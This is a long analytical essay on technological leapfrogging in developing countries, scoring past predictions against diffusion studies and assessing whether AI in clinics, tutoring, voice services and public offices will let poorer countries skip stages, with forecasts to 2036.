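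The twenty-year rule probably makes the record look worse. A claim made since the end of 2006 counts only if it included a deadline that has now passed. Four claims qualify, about WiMAX, M-Pesa in South Africa, Indian bank cards and India's digital identity. All four had deadlines of four years or less, which is very little time to replace anything. Three failed and one partly came true. Without them, 1 claim in 8 came true, or 38 percent if "partly" counts as half.

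Four of the open claims already look like failures. Google's balloons, the Honduran land registry, bitcoin in El Salvador and Nigeria's eNaira have all stalled or closed. If all four fail, the strict rate will fall to 1 in 16, or 6 percent.

### How far technologies usually spread

Larger samples can show whether 12 claims give a misleading picture. These samples all measure how far technologies spread, not whether predictions came true, but a technology has to spread before it can replace anything.

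The figures Kevin Kelly quoted in 2008, 6 of 67 for developing countries and 23 of 28 for rich ones, come from the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2008). Each of the 67 is a pair of one country and one technology, such as computers in Brazil, though the Bank's text sometimes mistakenly calls them countries. The thresholds are percentages of the average level of use in the ten countries that used a technology most, not shares of a national market. If those ten averaged 60 computers per 100 people, a country would pass the 5 percent threshold at 3 computers per 100 people and the 50 percent threshold at 30.

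The table shows how many pairs in developing countries passed each threshold. The last column gives the share for high-income OECD countries.

| Technology invented | Passed 5% | Passed 25% | Passed 50% | Passed 50% in rich countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800s | 216 | 38 (18%) | 8 (4%) | 50% |
| 1900–50 | 318 | 106 (33%) | 34 (11%) | 41% |
| 1950–75 | 98 | 24 (24%) | 4 (4%) | 78% |
| 1975–2000 | 67 | 24 (36%) | 6 (9%) | 82% |

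All six recent successes were in Europe and Central Asia. In sub-Saharan Africa, 12 pairs passed 5 percent, three passed 25 percent and none passed 50 percent.

The data end in 2003, so the newest technologies had little time to spread, and mobile phones have spread much more widely since. But lack of time can't explain the top row, because technologies from the 1800s had had at least a century to spread and only 4 percent of those pairs had passed the halfway mark.

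That row includes the telephone, which dates from 1876, so a country that went straight to mobile phones appears in the data as a place where the telephone stalled. Low use of an old technology can therefore be a sign of leapfrogging. The threshold is also demanding, since a country could serve most of its people with a technology and still use it less than half as much as the ten heaviest users. On the other hand, the table leaves out every pair that never reached 5 percent, which makes the spread of technology look more successful than it was. The 9 percent in the bottom row and the 8 percent for predictions measure different things, so their closeness is largely a coincidence.

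The World Bank also found that technologies that spread tend to start slowly and then speed up. Among pairs that passed 25 percent, technologies invented since 1975 took an average of 16 years to reach 5 percent and three more to reach 25 percent. Plug-in cars in China followed a similar path, rising from about 5 percent of car sales in 2020 to about half in 2025.

### What 13,000 firms use

A later World Bank project asked firms directly which technologies they used. *Bridging the Technological Divide* (Cirera, Comin and Cruz, 2022) analyzed the answers from more than 13,000 firms in 11 countries, including Burkina Faso, Malawi, Poland and South Korea. The survey covered more than 300 technologies and ranked those used for each task from most basic to most advanced. For sewing clothes, the ranking ran from needle and thread through hand-operated and semi-automatic machines to automated 3D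 knitting.

The survey took place only once, so it couldn't follow firms as they changed. Because large firms usually adopt a technology before small ones do, the three economists treated large firms as early adopters and small firms as late ones. If late adopters were leapfrogging, small firms would be nearly as likely as large ones to use the newest technology, while fewer of them would use the older one.

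Mobile phones fit the leapfrogging pattern. Small firms were almost as likely as large ones to use them for business, but much less likely to have a landline. The economists did not find this pattern for most other technologies, including those for weeding fields, designing clothes or setting prices in a shop. The more advanced the technology, the fewer small firms used it. Brookings' *Leapfrogging is rare*, a summary by the same team, calls frequent leapfrogging a myth and describes upgrading as "a continuous and accumulative process".

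The team also looked at a promising candidate for leapfrogging, apps that let farmers hire a tractor instead of buying one. In Kenya, 55 percent of farms with at least five workers rented tractors, and 37 percent of those renters used a digital platform. In Senegal 8 percent of renters used one, and in Brazil and Vietnam none did. Small farms had the most to gain from such apps, but large farms were more likely to use them.

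Firm size is a weak substitute for time, however. A tailor with six employees may never need design software, no matter how long it has been on sale, because it wouldn't pay for itself. The gap between small and large firms may therefore reflect what each can use profitably rather than when each will adopt it. The method can also miss real leaps, because a large new factory that skips several stages by installing robots on its first day looks like any other large firm with advanced equipment. The finding is good evidence that small firms rarely jump to the newest technology, but weaker evidence about whether countries do. Repeating the survey with the same firms would be a much better test.

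In the survey, about 83 percent of manufacturers still made their main product chiefly by hand or with manually operated machines.

### Technologies arrive sooner but people use them less

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. In their analysis, a country can be behind because it has a long adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival there, or because it uses the technology less intensively after it arrives.

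To distinguish late adoption from low use, they plotted each technology's use over time, relative to the size of the economy. The curves have much the same shape everywhere, rising steeply and then flattening. A country's curve is further to the right if it adopts the technology late, and lower if it uses the technology less, even after decades.

Average adoption lags fell from 130 years for the mechanical spindle, which spins thread, to 6 years for the internet. They fell faster in poor countries than in rich ones, and Comin (2016) noted that mobile phones and the internet reached rich and poor countries within a few years of each other. But the gap in use grew. On average, countries outside the West used a technology 47 percent as intensively as Western countries did, even relative to their smaller economies. The figure was about 83 percent for spindles and 27 percent for cars. Comin and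 Mestieri calculate that differences in when technologies arrived and how much people used them explain three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820.

The record suggests that introducing a technology has become fairly easy and that getting it widely used is harder. In Africa, for example, most people live within range of a mobile internet network but don't use it. Many leapfrogging predictions are instead based on the assumption that a technology's arrival is the hard part.

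A newer study has more encouraging results, mostly because of how it measures use. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the analysis to 31 technologies for the World Intellectual Property Organization. They found that the gap in use was still widening for technologies invented before 1990 but narrowing for three newer ones, the 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. They estimate that developing countries use 4G 35 percent more intensively than advanced economies do, and they call this compelling evidence of leapfrogging. But for these three technologies they counted everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. They estimate that the use of mobile phones themselves in developing countries is 43 percent of the level in advanced economies.

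These studies support one another less than they seem to. Diego Comin helped build the database behind the World Bank's 2008 figures, co-wrote the firm survey and the study of adoption lags, and advised on the newest study. Three of the four studies use that database, so they would share any flaw in it.

### Testing the warning signs

A useful warning sign has to be visible when someone makes the prediction. Critics of leapfrogging often point to five:

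- The new technology needs the old stage in order to work.
- Existing organizations have to change how they do their jobs.
- Nobody earns money from serving the next user.
- The evidence comes mainly from one country.
- The forecaster sells the product.

The grid applies them to the 12 settled claims, which include at least one from each group.

| Claim | Needs old stage | Organizations must change | No profit in next user | One-country evidence | Forecaster sells it | Verdict |
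|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negroponte, telephones | No | No | No | No | No | Came true |
| Eager, links between cities | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Knight, African internet | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Reddy and Goldemberg, energy | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| India's digital identity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Wan Gang, clean cars | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
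| WiMAX Forum | No | No | No | No | Yes | Did not |
| G8 task force, solar | No | No | Yes | No | No | Did not |
| Brazil's energy plan | No | No | No | No | No | Did not |
| Vodacom, M-Pesa | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Did not |
| Kant, Indian cards | No | No | Yes | No | No | Did not |
| Rwanda's Vision 2020 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Did not |

Some of these answers are debatable. Mobile phones needed cables between towns, but they get a "no" for needing the old stage because they replaced the wire to each home. Growth on little energy arguably still needs heavy industry, which would change two answers in the first column to "yes". It is also hard to fill in such a grid without being influenced by how the claims turned out.

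None of the eight claims with at least one warning sign came true, though three partly did. Of the four claims with no signs, one came true, two partly did and one failed. Counting "partly" as half, the success rate was 19 percent for claims with warning signs and 50 percent for those without. The signs seem to help a little in predicting which claims will fail, but the number of signs doesn't predict the outcome. India's digital identity had three signs and partly succeeded, while Brazil's energy plan had none and failed because the economy grew too slowly.

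**The new technology needs the old stage.** All three claims with this sign partly came true. Indians used paper documents to get their digital identity, and Chinese electric carmakers bought parts from suppliers to the petrol car industry. Both countries built up the old stage and the new one together, so this sign seems to predict that the old stage will survive, not that the new technology will fail. The World Bank described a more severe case, in which the lack of a basic technology such as electricity stops the new one from spreading at all.

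**Existing organizations have to change.** Only two claims have this sign, and one of them partly came true, so the grid can't show much, and the better evidence is elsewhere. The World Bank rated its information technology projects satisfactory less often than its projects as a whole, and in Peru, laptops without a change in teaching didn't improve test scores.

**The evidence comes mainly from one country.** Vodacom was copying Kenya, and Rwanda's planners took inspiration from Singapore. Both claims failed, but that could easily be chance. Half of the 12 claims failed, so two picked at random would both be failures 23 percent of the time. Mobile money is a larger test, and most of the countries that tried it did not leapfrog banks.

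**The forecaster sells the product.** Both claims with this sign also failed, and the same calculation applies. Sellers can also be too pessimistic, though. Motorola's forecast for mobile phones was far too low.

### Signs that failed

A lack of profit did not reliably predict failure, since two of the four claims with this problem partly came true. The World Bank argued that technologies often fail to spread because rules or local conditions stop firms from making money from them. That fits mobile phones, which spread once private companies could sell them, and solar kits, which few villagers could afford. But India's government paid to enroll 600 million people in its identity system, and China's spent heavily on electric cars until they could sell with less help. India's phone payment system charged people nothing to send money, and it outgrew cards. It is more useful to ask whether customers,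 companies or the state will keep paying for each new user.

A slow start is also a weak sign that a prediction will fail. China missed its 2011 target for electric and hybrid cars by a wide margin, and mobile money did poorly in Tanzania for its first few years, but use of both technologies later grew rapidly.

Whether a claim set its own deadline separated hits from misses better than any of the five signs. Of the 12 claims, eight set a deadline, and six of those failed. None of the other four failed outright. If deadlines made no difference, all six failures would fall among those eight claims only 3 percent of the time. This doesn't mean that forecasters should avoid dates, because some of the difference reflects how easy the claims were to prove wrong. A vague prediction can be given twenty years to come true and then be read generously, while a precise one can fail by a few percent,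 as Rwanda's did.

A rival that is already improving may be another sign that a prediction will fail. WiMAX lost to LTE, which mobile companies could add to their existing networks. South Africa's banks had opened millions of cheap accounts before M-Pesa arrived. When Kant predicted the end of cards, Indian banks had already issued hundreds of millions of them. Landlines were a much weaker rival to mobile phones, since most countries had built them slowly. But this sign was identified by looking at the failures, so it can't be tested on the same predictions.

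### When the skeptics were wrong

On the strict count, someone who had rejected all 12 claims would have been right about 11. They would have been wrong only about telephones, which changed more lives than everything else in the table. The count gives every claim equal weight, so a low base rate doesn't show that leapfrogging is unimportant.

Several skeptics went wrong by judging a technology on its price or quality at the time, both of which improved quickly. Uimonen did this with internet access, the ITU with mobile phones in 1998, and Elon Musk with BYD. Kevin Kelly made a different mistake about landlines by looking at their growth instead of how few there were.

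The weaknesses that Wang and Kimble saw in China's electric car industry were also problems that money and time could fix.

Skeptical predictions about people and institutions have held up better. Heeks was right that most Africans would need help to use digital government, and CGAP was right to be less sure about savings and credit than about payments. Phones became cheaper every year without ministries having to change how they worked, but the cost of keeping good records or training teachers did not fall in the same way.

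## Predictions that AI will let poorer countries skip stages

According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), artificial intelligence could let developing countries do "in a decade what might otherwise take a century". For this to happen, the Bank says, governments would have to move quickly to improve electricity, internet connections, skills and institutions, and AI tools would have to suit local languages and needs.

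Taken literally, this prediction is about going through a stage faster, which isn't leapfrogging. But the Bank's reasoning does involve skipping something, because it argues that AI could give millions of people access to expert knowledge before countries have trained enough doctors, teachers and officials, which can take generations.

In the Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises developing countries' potential growth in the 2020s from 4.1 to 4.9 percent a year. A decade at the higher rate would produce as much growth as about twelve years at the lower one. That is far less than a century of economic growth in ten years, but it doesn't contradict the Bank's slogan, which is about expert skills rather than GDP.

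Other recent predictions are vaguer and don't specify a stage that countries will skip. Bill Gates said in February 2025 that within a decade AI would make great medical advice and tutoring free and commonplace. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation promised $50 million in funding and technology to bring AI to 1,000 African primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028. In *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (allAfrica, July 2026), three International Monetary Fund economists described planting advice on basic phones and better-targeted tax audits as early signs of a broader transformation. Patel's *Africa's tech leapfrog* (2026) presented AI as the continent's next leap after mobile phones.

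The World Bank's case contains four claims that do:

- AI advice can stand in for scarce doctors, teachers and farm advisers.
- Talking to a basic phone can replace owning a computer and knowing how to read.
- Countries can use existing or small AI models without building national data centers.
- Public offices can use AI without complete digital records.

### How widely poorer countries use AI

High-income countries began using the steam engine about 80 years before poorer countries adopted it widely. The World Bank puts the lag at 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, half of its traffic came from middle-income countries.

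That comparison exaggerates how much faster AI reached poorer countries, because the older lags run until those countries used the technology widely, while the ChatGPT figure shows only that people there had started. Middle-income countries also have about three-quarters of the world's people but produced half of the traffic, so the average person in a high-income country used ChatGPT roughly four times as much as the average person in a middle-income one.

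By April 2025, almost one in four internet users in high-income countries were using ChatGPT, compared with under 5 percent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 percent in low-income countries. Fewer than a quarter of people in low-income countries were online that year, so fewer than two in every 1,000 people there used ChatGPT.

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product in each period. The table combines figures from Microsoft (2026) and Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). Figures for the latest quarter come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

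| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

The gap has widened in percentage points but hardly in relative terms. Over the whole period, use grew by 26 percent in the North and 24 percent in the South. Poorer countries are neither catching up nor falling much further behind.

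The average for the South also combines very different rates of AI use. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), which explains Microsoft's method, put South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa below 13 percent, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives less than 10 percent for many lower-income economies. Microsoft bases the estimates largely on data from Windows computers and adjusts them for computer ownership and phone use. They are least certain in countries where few people have a computer.

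Anthropic's data on its Claude models show the same link with income. In the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected from the country's population. People in low-use countries were more likely than those in high-use countries to hand whole tasks to Claude rather than work through them with it. According to the report, AI could widen the income gap between countries if heavy users gain most.

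Businesses in richer and poorer countries look more equal in their use of AI. About a fifth of small firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand use AI chatbots, compared with a quarter of firms in the United States. But the World Bank surveyed only registered firms with at least five workers, and more than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries work for themselves.

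### Advice without enough experts

Rich countries spent generations training doctors and teachers until almost everyone could consult one. Low-income countries are still far from that stage, with about 900 radiologists in total, or roughly one for every million people.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Sautmann and Schwartz (2026) start from the hope that language models can improve medical decisions without much new infrastructure. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested this on a large scale. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have medical training but are not doctors. OpenAI's GPT-4o checked the officers' notes in the background as they typed and flagged possible mistakes, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

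*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an early study by OpenAI and Penda, found that clinicians with an AI decision-support tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors.

A randomized trial then tested whether patients did better with the tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* covered 9,691 patients in 16 clinics between April and July 2025, with 52 clinical officers using the tool and 51 working without it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients with the tool and 2.0 percent without it. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The trial found the tool safe but did not show that it helped patients.

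The trial may have missed a modest benefit, because nearly all patients in both groups recovered. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and newer models are much better. On the other hand, Penda was an unusually good place to try the tool, because it already had electronic patient records and had used simpler advice software for years. Even there, clinicians used the first version of the AI tool in only about 60 percent of visits.

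Less well-equipped clinics have had more trouble. In a Nigerian study that the World Bank describes, a language model did not reliably catch missed diagnoses. Health workers found its feedback helpful but were poor at telling good advice from bad. Clinics would still need experts if no one else could spot the bad advice. In Rwanda, researchers recorded consultations so that a model could suggest referrals, but nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete.

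Very little research measures what happens to patients. A World Bank team found 9,762 studies of AI in health care. Only 57 were tests with real patients, in places with few resources, of tools for frontline health workers, and only 17 of those measured effects on health, quality of care or efficiency.

The evidence is strongest for software that reads medical images. In Bangladesh, AI screening for an eye disease caused by diabetes let clinics check nearly 40 percent more patients a day. The World Health Organization has recommended software for reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis since 2021. Reading an image is a narrow task, and a technician can take the image without knowing how to interpret it, so a clinic that uses the software comes close to skipping the radiologist. The savings depend on what a clinic already has. In India the software cost less than paying radiologists, while in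 Nigerian screening camps it found only eight additional tuberculosis cases and raised costs considerably.

In education, Owen Henkel and colleagues tested Rori, an AI mathematics tutor that works through WhatsApp, with about 1,000 pupils in 11 Ghanaian schools. Pupils in the Rori group could use a phone for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months, on top of their normal lessons. Their scores improved by about 0.36 standard deviations more than other pupils', enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. Rori cost about $5 per pupil.

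The World Bank describes this gain as nearly a full year of learning. The same report also treats one standard deviation as at least 4.7 years of schooling, which would make Rori's effect 1.7 years. The test scores are more reliable than either conversion. Rori's result is also well above the average gain from AI tutoring, which was 0.12 standard deviations across six studies in five countries. In Türkiye, students with unrestricted access to a chatbot later did worse without it than students who had never used one, because many had used it to do their work for them.

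None of these tutors replaced teachers, and the World Bank concludes that the tutors work best alongside them. Farm advice needs less support. In the Indian state of Telangana, farmers who received AI weather forecasts changed how much they spent on their crops, which did not require changes at a school or clinic. Nuru, an app that works offline, was better than government farm advisers at identifying diseased leaves.

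In clinics and schools, this claim has three of the five warning signs. Trained staff still have to examine patients or keep pupils working, organizations have to change their routines, and serving another poor patient or pupil rarely makes money. For farm advice, the only warning sign is the lack of profit.

### Talking to a basic phone

People in poorer countries have largely gone online by phone without first owning a computer. AI could extend this to people who have no smartphone and can't read. A caller asks a question, and software turns the speech into text, passes it to a language model and reads out the answer. This works on any phone that can make calls, and according to the World Bank, many more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone.

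Each step has to work in the caller's language. If, to use invented figures, the software correctly recognizes 85 percent of questions and the model answers 90 percent of those well, about 77 percent of callers get a good answer. That share could be much lower for a language with few recordings available for training.

Adegoke (2026), in *AI's uncertain opportunity for Africa*, reports that the absence of African languages from large models has become a major concern for the continent's policymakers. In a World Bank survey, more than three-quarters of the low- and lower-middle-income governments that replied named weak support for local languages as an important obstacle. Developers are working on this. For example, the African company Lelapa AI trained a small model, InkubaLM, on five African languages, out of well over a thousand on the continent.

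The better-tested services use text, which many people can't read. In sub-Saharan Africa, 89 percent of ten-year-olds can't understand a simple passage, so the children who most need a tutor like Rori may be the least able to use it.

Reaching people is also easier than helping them. A WhatsApp assistant in Kenya gave small-business owners advice on stock, customers and marketing. It helped only those whose businesses were already doing well, partly because they were better at choosing which advice to follow. Teachers in Sierra Leone, however, preferred an AI assistant on WhatsApp to searching the web because its answers were more relevant and used less mobile data.

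Voice advice has just one warning sign, which is that somebody has to pay for the call and the computing, and people who can't afford a smartphone can't pay much for either. Users don't need computers, and no ministry has to reorganize before they can use it.

### Using other countries' models

The most advanced AI requires enormous data centers. The World Bank expects the largest American cloud companies to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said in the announcement of the Bank's report that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI (World Bank, 2026). Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, points out that many of their governments are too deep in debt to pay for costly AI industries.

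This claim is the safest of the four, mainly because it is the most modest. In 2025 more than half of the people using ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini were in developing countries, and hardly any of those countries had trained a leading model. Most rich countries haven't either. Belgium, for example, uses American AI, as Ghana does. Ghana would be buying a product from the few countries that make it, as it does with aircraft, so it wouldn't be skipping a stage that rich countries generally went through.

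Imported models can work poorly in local conditions. A British tool for sorting suspected COVID-19 patients became much less accurate with data from Viet Nam, where the patients were different. An eye-screening tool rejected more than 20 percent of nurses' photographs because the lighting in the clinics didn't match the images it was trained on. Developers can often fix these problems by adapting an existing model with local data, which costs far less than training a new one. They can also build small models for a single job, some of which run on a phone without internet access.

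Depending on foreign companies is a longer-term risk. The World Bank warns that prices could rise because AI companies are selling below cost to gain customers. The share of important new models that anyone may download and modify has also been falling since 2020. But a company can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, so countries could keep using at least the older ones.

Some Africans want to produce AI as well as use it. The B&FT column *Technological Leapfrogging in the AI Age* (2026) draws on mobile money for lessons on how to become a producer. Africa Is Country's *The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (2026) contrasts hopes of leapfrogging with warnings of a new "extraction economy". Kenyan workers who labeled training data for leading AI models, for instance, earned as little as $1.32 an hour in 2023. The dispute is about who makes AI and who profits from it,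 so using foreign models well wouldn't settle it.

This claim has none of the five warning signs.

### Public offices with incomplete records

The World Bank's announcement describes AI as especially valuable in countries that lack reliable records. Yet the Bank's advice to governments starts with digitizing old records and connecting separate databases. Governments name data quality and availability as the most common obstacle to using AI internally.

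One reason is the kind of AI they buy. In the procurement records that the Bank studied, nearly four-fifths of the systems make predictions or optimize something, and only 7.6 percent generate text or images. Predictive systems learn from past cases, so an office with poor records has little to train them on.

Togo came closest to doing without a register of poor people. In 2020 its government wanted to send emergency cash to the rural poor but had no such register. Researchers used satellite images to find the poorest areas and phone records to estimate which people there were poorest. The government paid them through mobile money, though they needed a voter card to sign up. Choosing recipients this way missed fewer poor people than choosing by location alone, but the researchers estimated that a full register of households would have worked better. In Bangladesh, a similar use of phone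 data identified poor households less accurately than traditional methods did.

The most impressive results come from offices with good records. South Africa's tax authority automatically assessed 5.8 million returns in 2025 and paid more than $580 million in refunds within 72 hours. It could do this because employers and banks already report what they pay people. In Brazil, software that reads scanned court papers cut the time needed to check an appeal's eligibility from 40 minutes to five seconds.

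As the Brazilian example suggests, AI could make it much cheaper to turn paper records into usable data, since it can read old ledgers and match different spellings of a name. But it can't recover births or land sales that were never recorded.

The same three warning signs apply here as for clinics and schools, and earlier digital government projects often failed for similar reasons. By mid-2026, Rwanda was the only one of the world's 25 low-income countries that had published a national AI strategy.

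### Why AI might be different

Mobile phones are the clearest case of leapfrogging, and AI shares several of their advantages. It can reach people through phones they already own. Adding another user costs little; Rori, for example, costs $5 per pupil. AI also improves within months without users buying new equipment, because the model runs on remote servers.

AI has improved fast. As of December 2026, the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. The best downloadable models are only months behind. Most of the trials in poorer countries tested much weaker systems, so their results probably understate what AI could do there now.

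AI can also supply some of the skills and tools it depends on, which is the best reason to expect more leapfrogging from it than from earlier technologies. A language model can teach a nurse, translate a manual or write the software that a clinic lacks, whereas solar panels need electricians who have to be trained by other means.

The counterargument is that better advice doesn't help much when something else is missing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinic gives the right advice to 60 percent of patients and has the right medicine in stock half of the time. About 30 percent of patients get proper treatment. If AI raises the share who get the right advice to 90 percent, 45 percent get proper treatment. Even perfect advice would raise that only to 50 percent. Similarly, a better AI tutor would not give a school electricity or internet access. Among rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa,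 32 percent lack regular electricity and 68 percent lack a consistent internet connection.

A lack of medicine, electricity and records is a better reason to doubt that AI will let poorer countries skip stages than the mistakes of current models, since skeptics have often gone wrong by judging a technology on its early quality. These shortages matter less for advice that a farmer can act on alone than for services that a clinic, school or ministry has to deliver.

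### Four forecasts for 2036

The forecasts below run to the end of 2036, a decade after the World Bank's report. "Low-income" means the 25 countries the Bank now classifies that way. Each forecast starts from 14 percent, the success rate that Laplace's rule gives for the 12 settled claims, and is then adjusted by judgment, in percentage points.

| By the end of 2036 | Start | Raised by | Lowered by | Probability |
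|---|---|---|---|---|
| In at least 13 low-income countries, health workers will use AI advice in more than half of public primary care visits | 14% | 12 | 16 | 10% |
| More than half of adults in low-income countries will use AI at least once a month, while fewer than a quarter of households there own a computer | 14% | 26 | 15 | 25% |
| More than half of working-age people in the Global South will use AI by Microsoft's measure, while most countries there have never trained a model on the research group Epoch AI's list of notable models | 14% | 56 | 5 | 65% |
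| At least five low-income countries will use AI to decide most applications for a national cash benefit while registering fewer than three-quarters of births | 14% | 3 | 12 | 5% |

The health forecast is more likely to come true because medical AI is improving quickly and doctors will almost certainly remain scarce, so only the spread of AI is in doubt. However, the obstacles to that spread lower the forecast's probability by more than these facts raise it. Most clinics in these countries would first need reliable power, devices and patient records. Staff would also have to change how they work, and a government or donor would have to keep paying.

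Monthly use of AI gets a larger increase because it depends on phones instead of institutions, and computers will probably stay rare. The reduction is there because few people can use AI today. ITU's 2026 estimates for low-income countries are that 57 percent of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone and 32 percent of the population is online, up from an estimated 23 percent in 2025. Voice services could reach the rest, but they would have to work in many more languages, and someone would have to pay for the calls. A survey that also recorded whether people can read would test the harder part of the claim.

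The forecast about models gets the largest increase because it has no warning signs and few countries are likely to train a notable model. Most of the doubt is about use. If the share in the Global South keeps rising at the latest quarter's rate of 0.8 percentage points, it will reach 49.8 percent by the end of 2036. Technologies often spread faster after a slow start, so the share will probably pass half by then. Higher prices or restrictions on access could prevent that, so the forecast about use gets a small reduction.

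Togo showed that a government can choose recipients without a full register, which slightly raises the forecast about public offices, but the three warning signs lower it by more. A government organized enough to run such a system is also likely to register more births, as India did while it built its digital identity system. In that case AI would spread, but the country would not have skipped the stage of building records.
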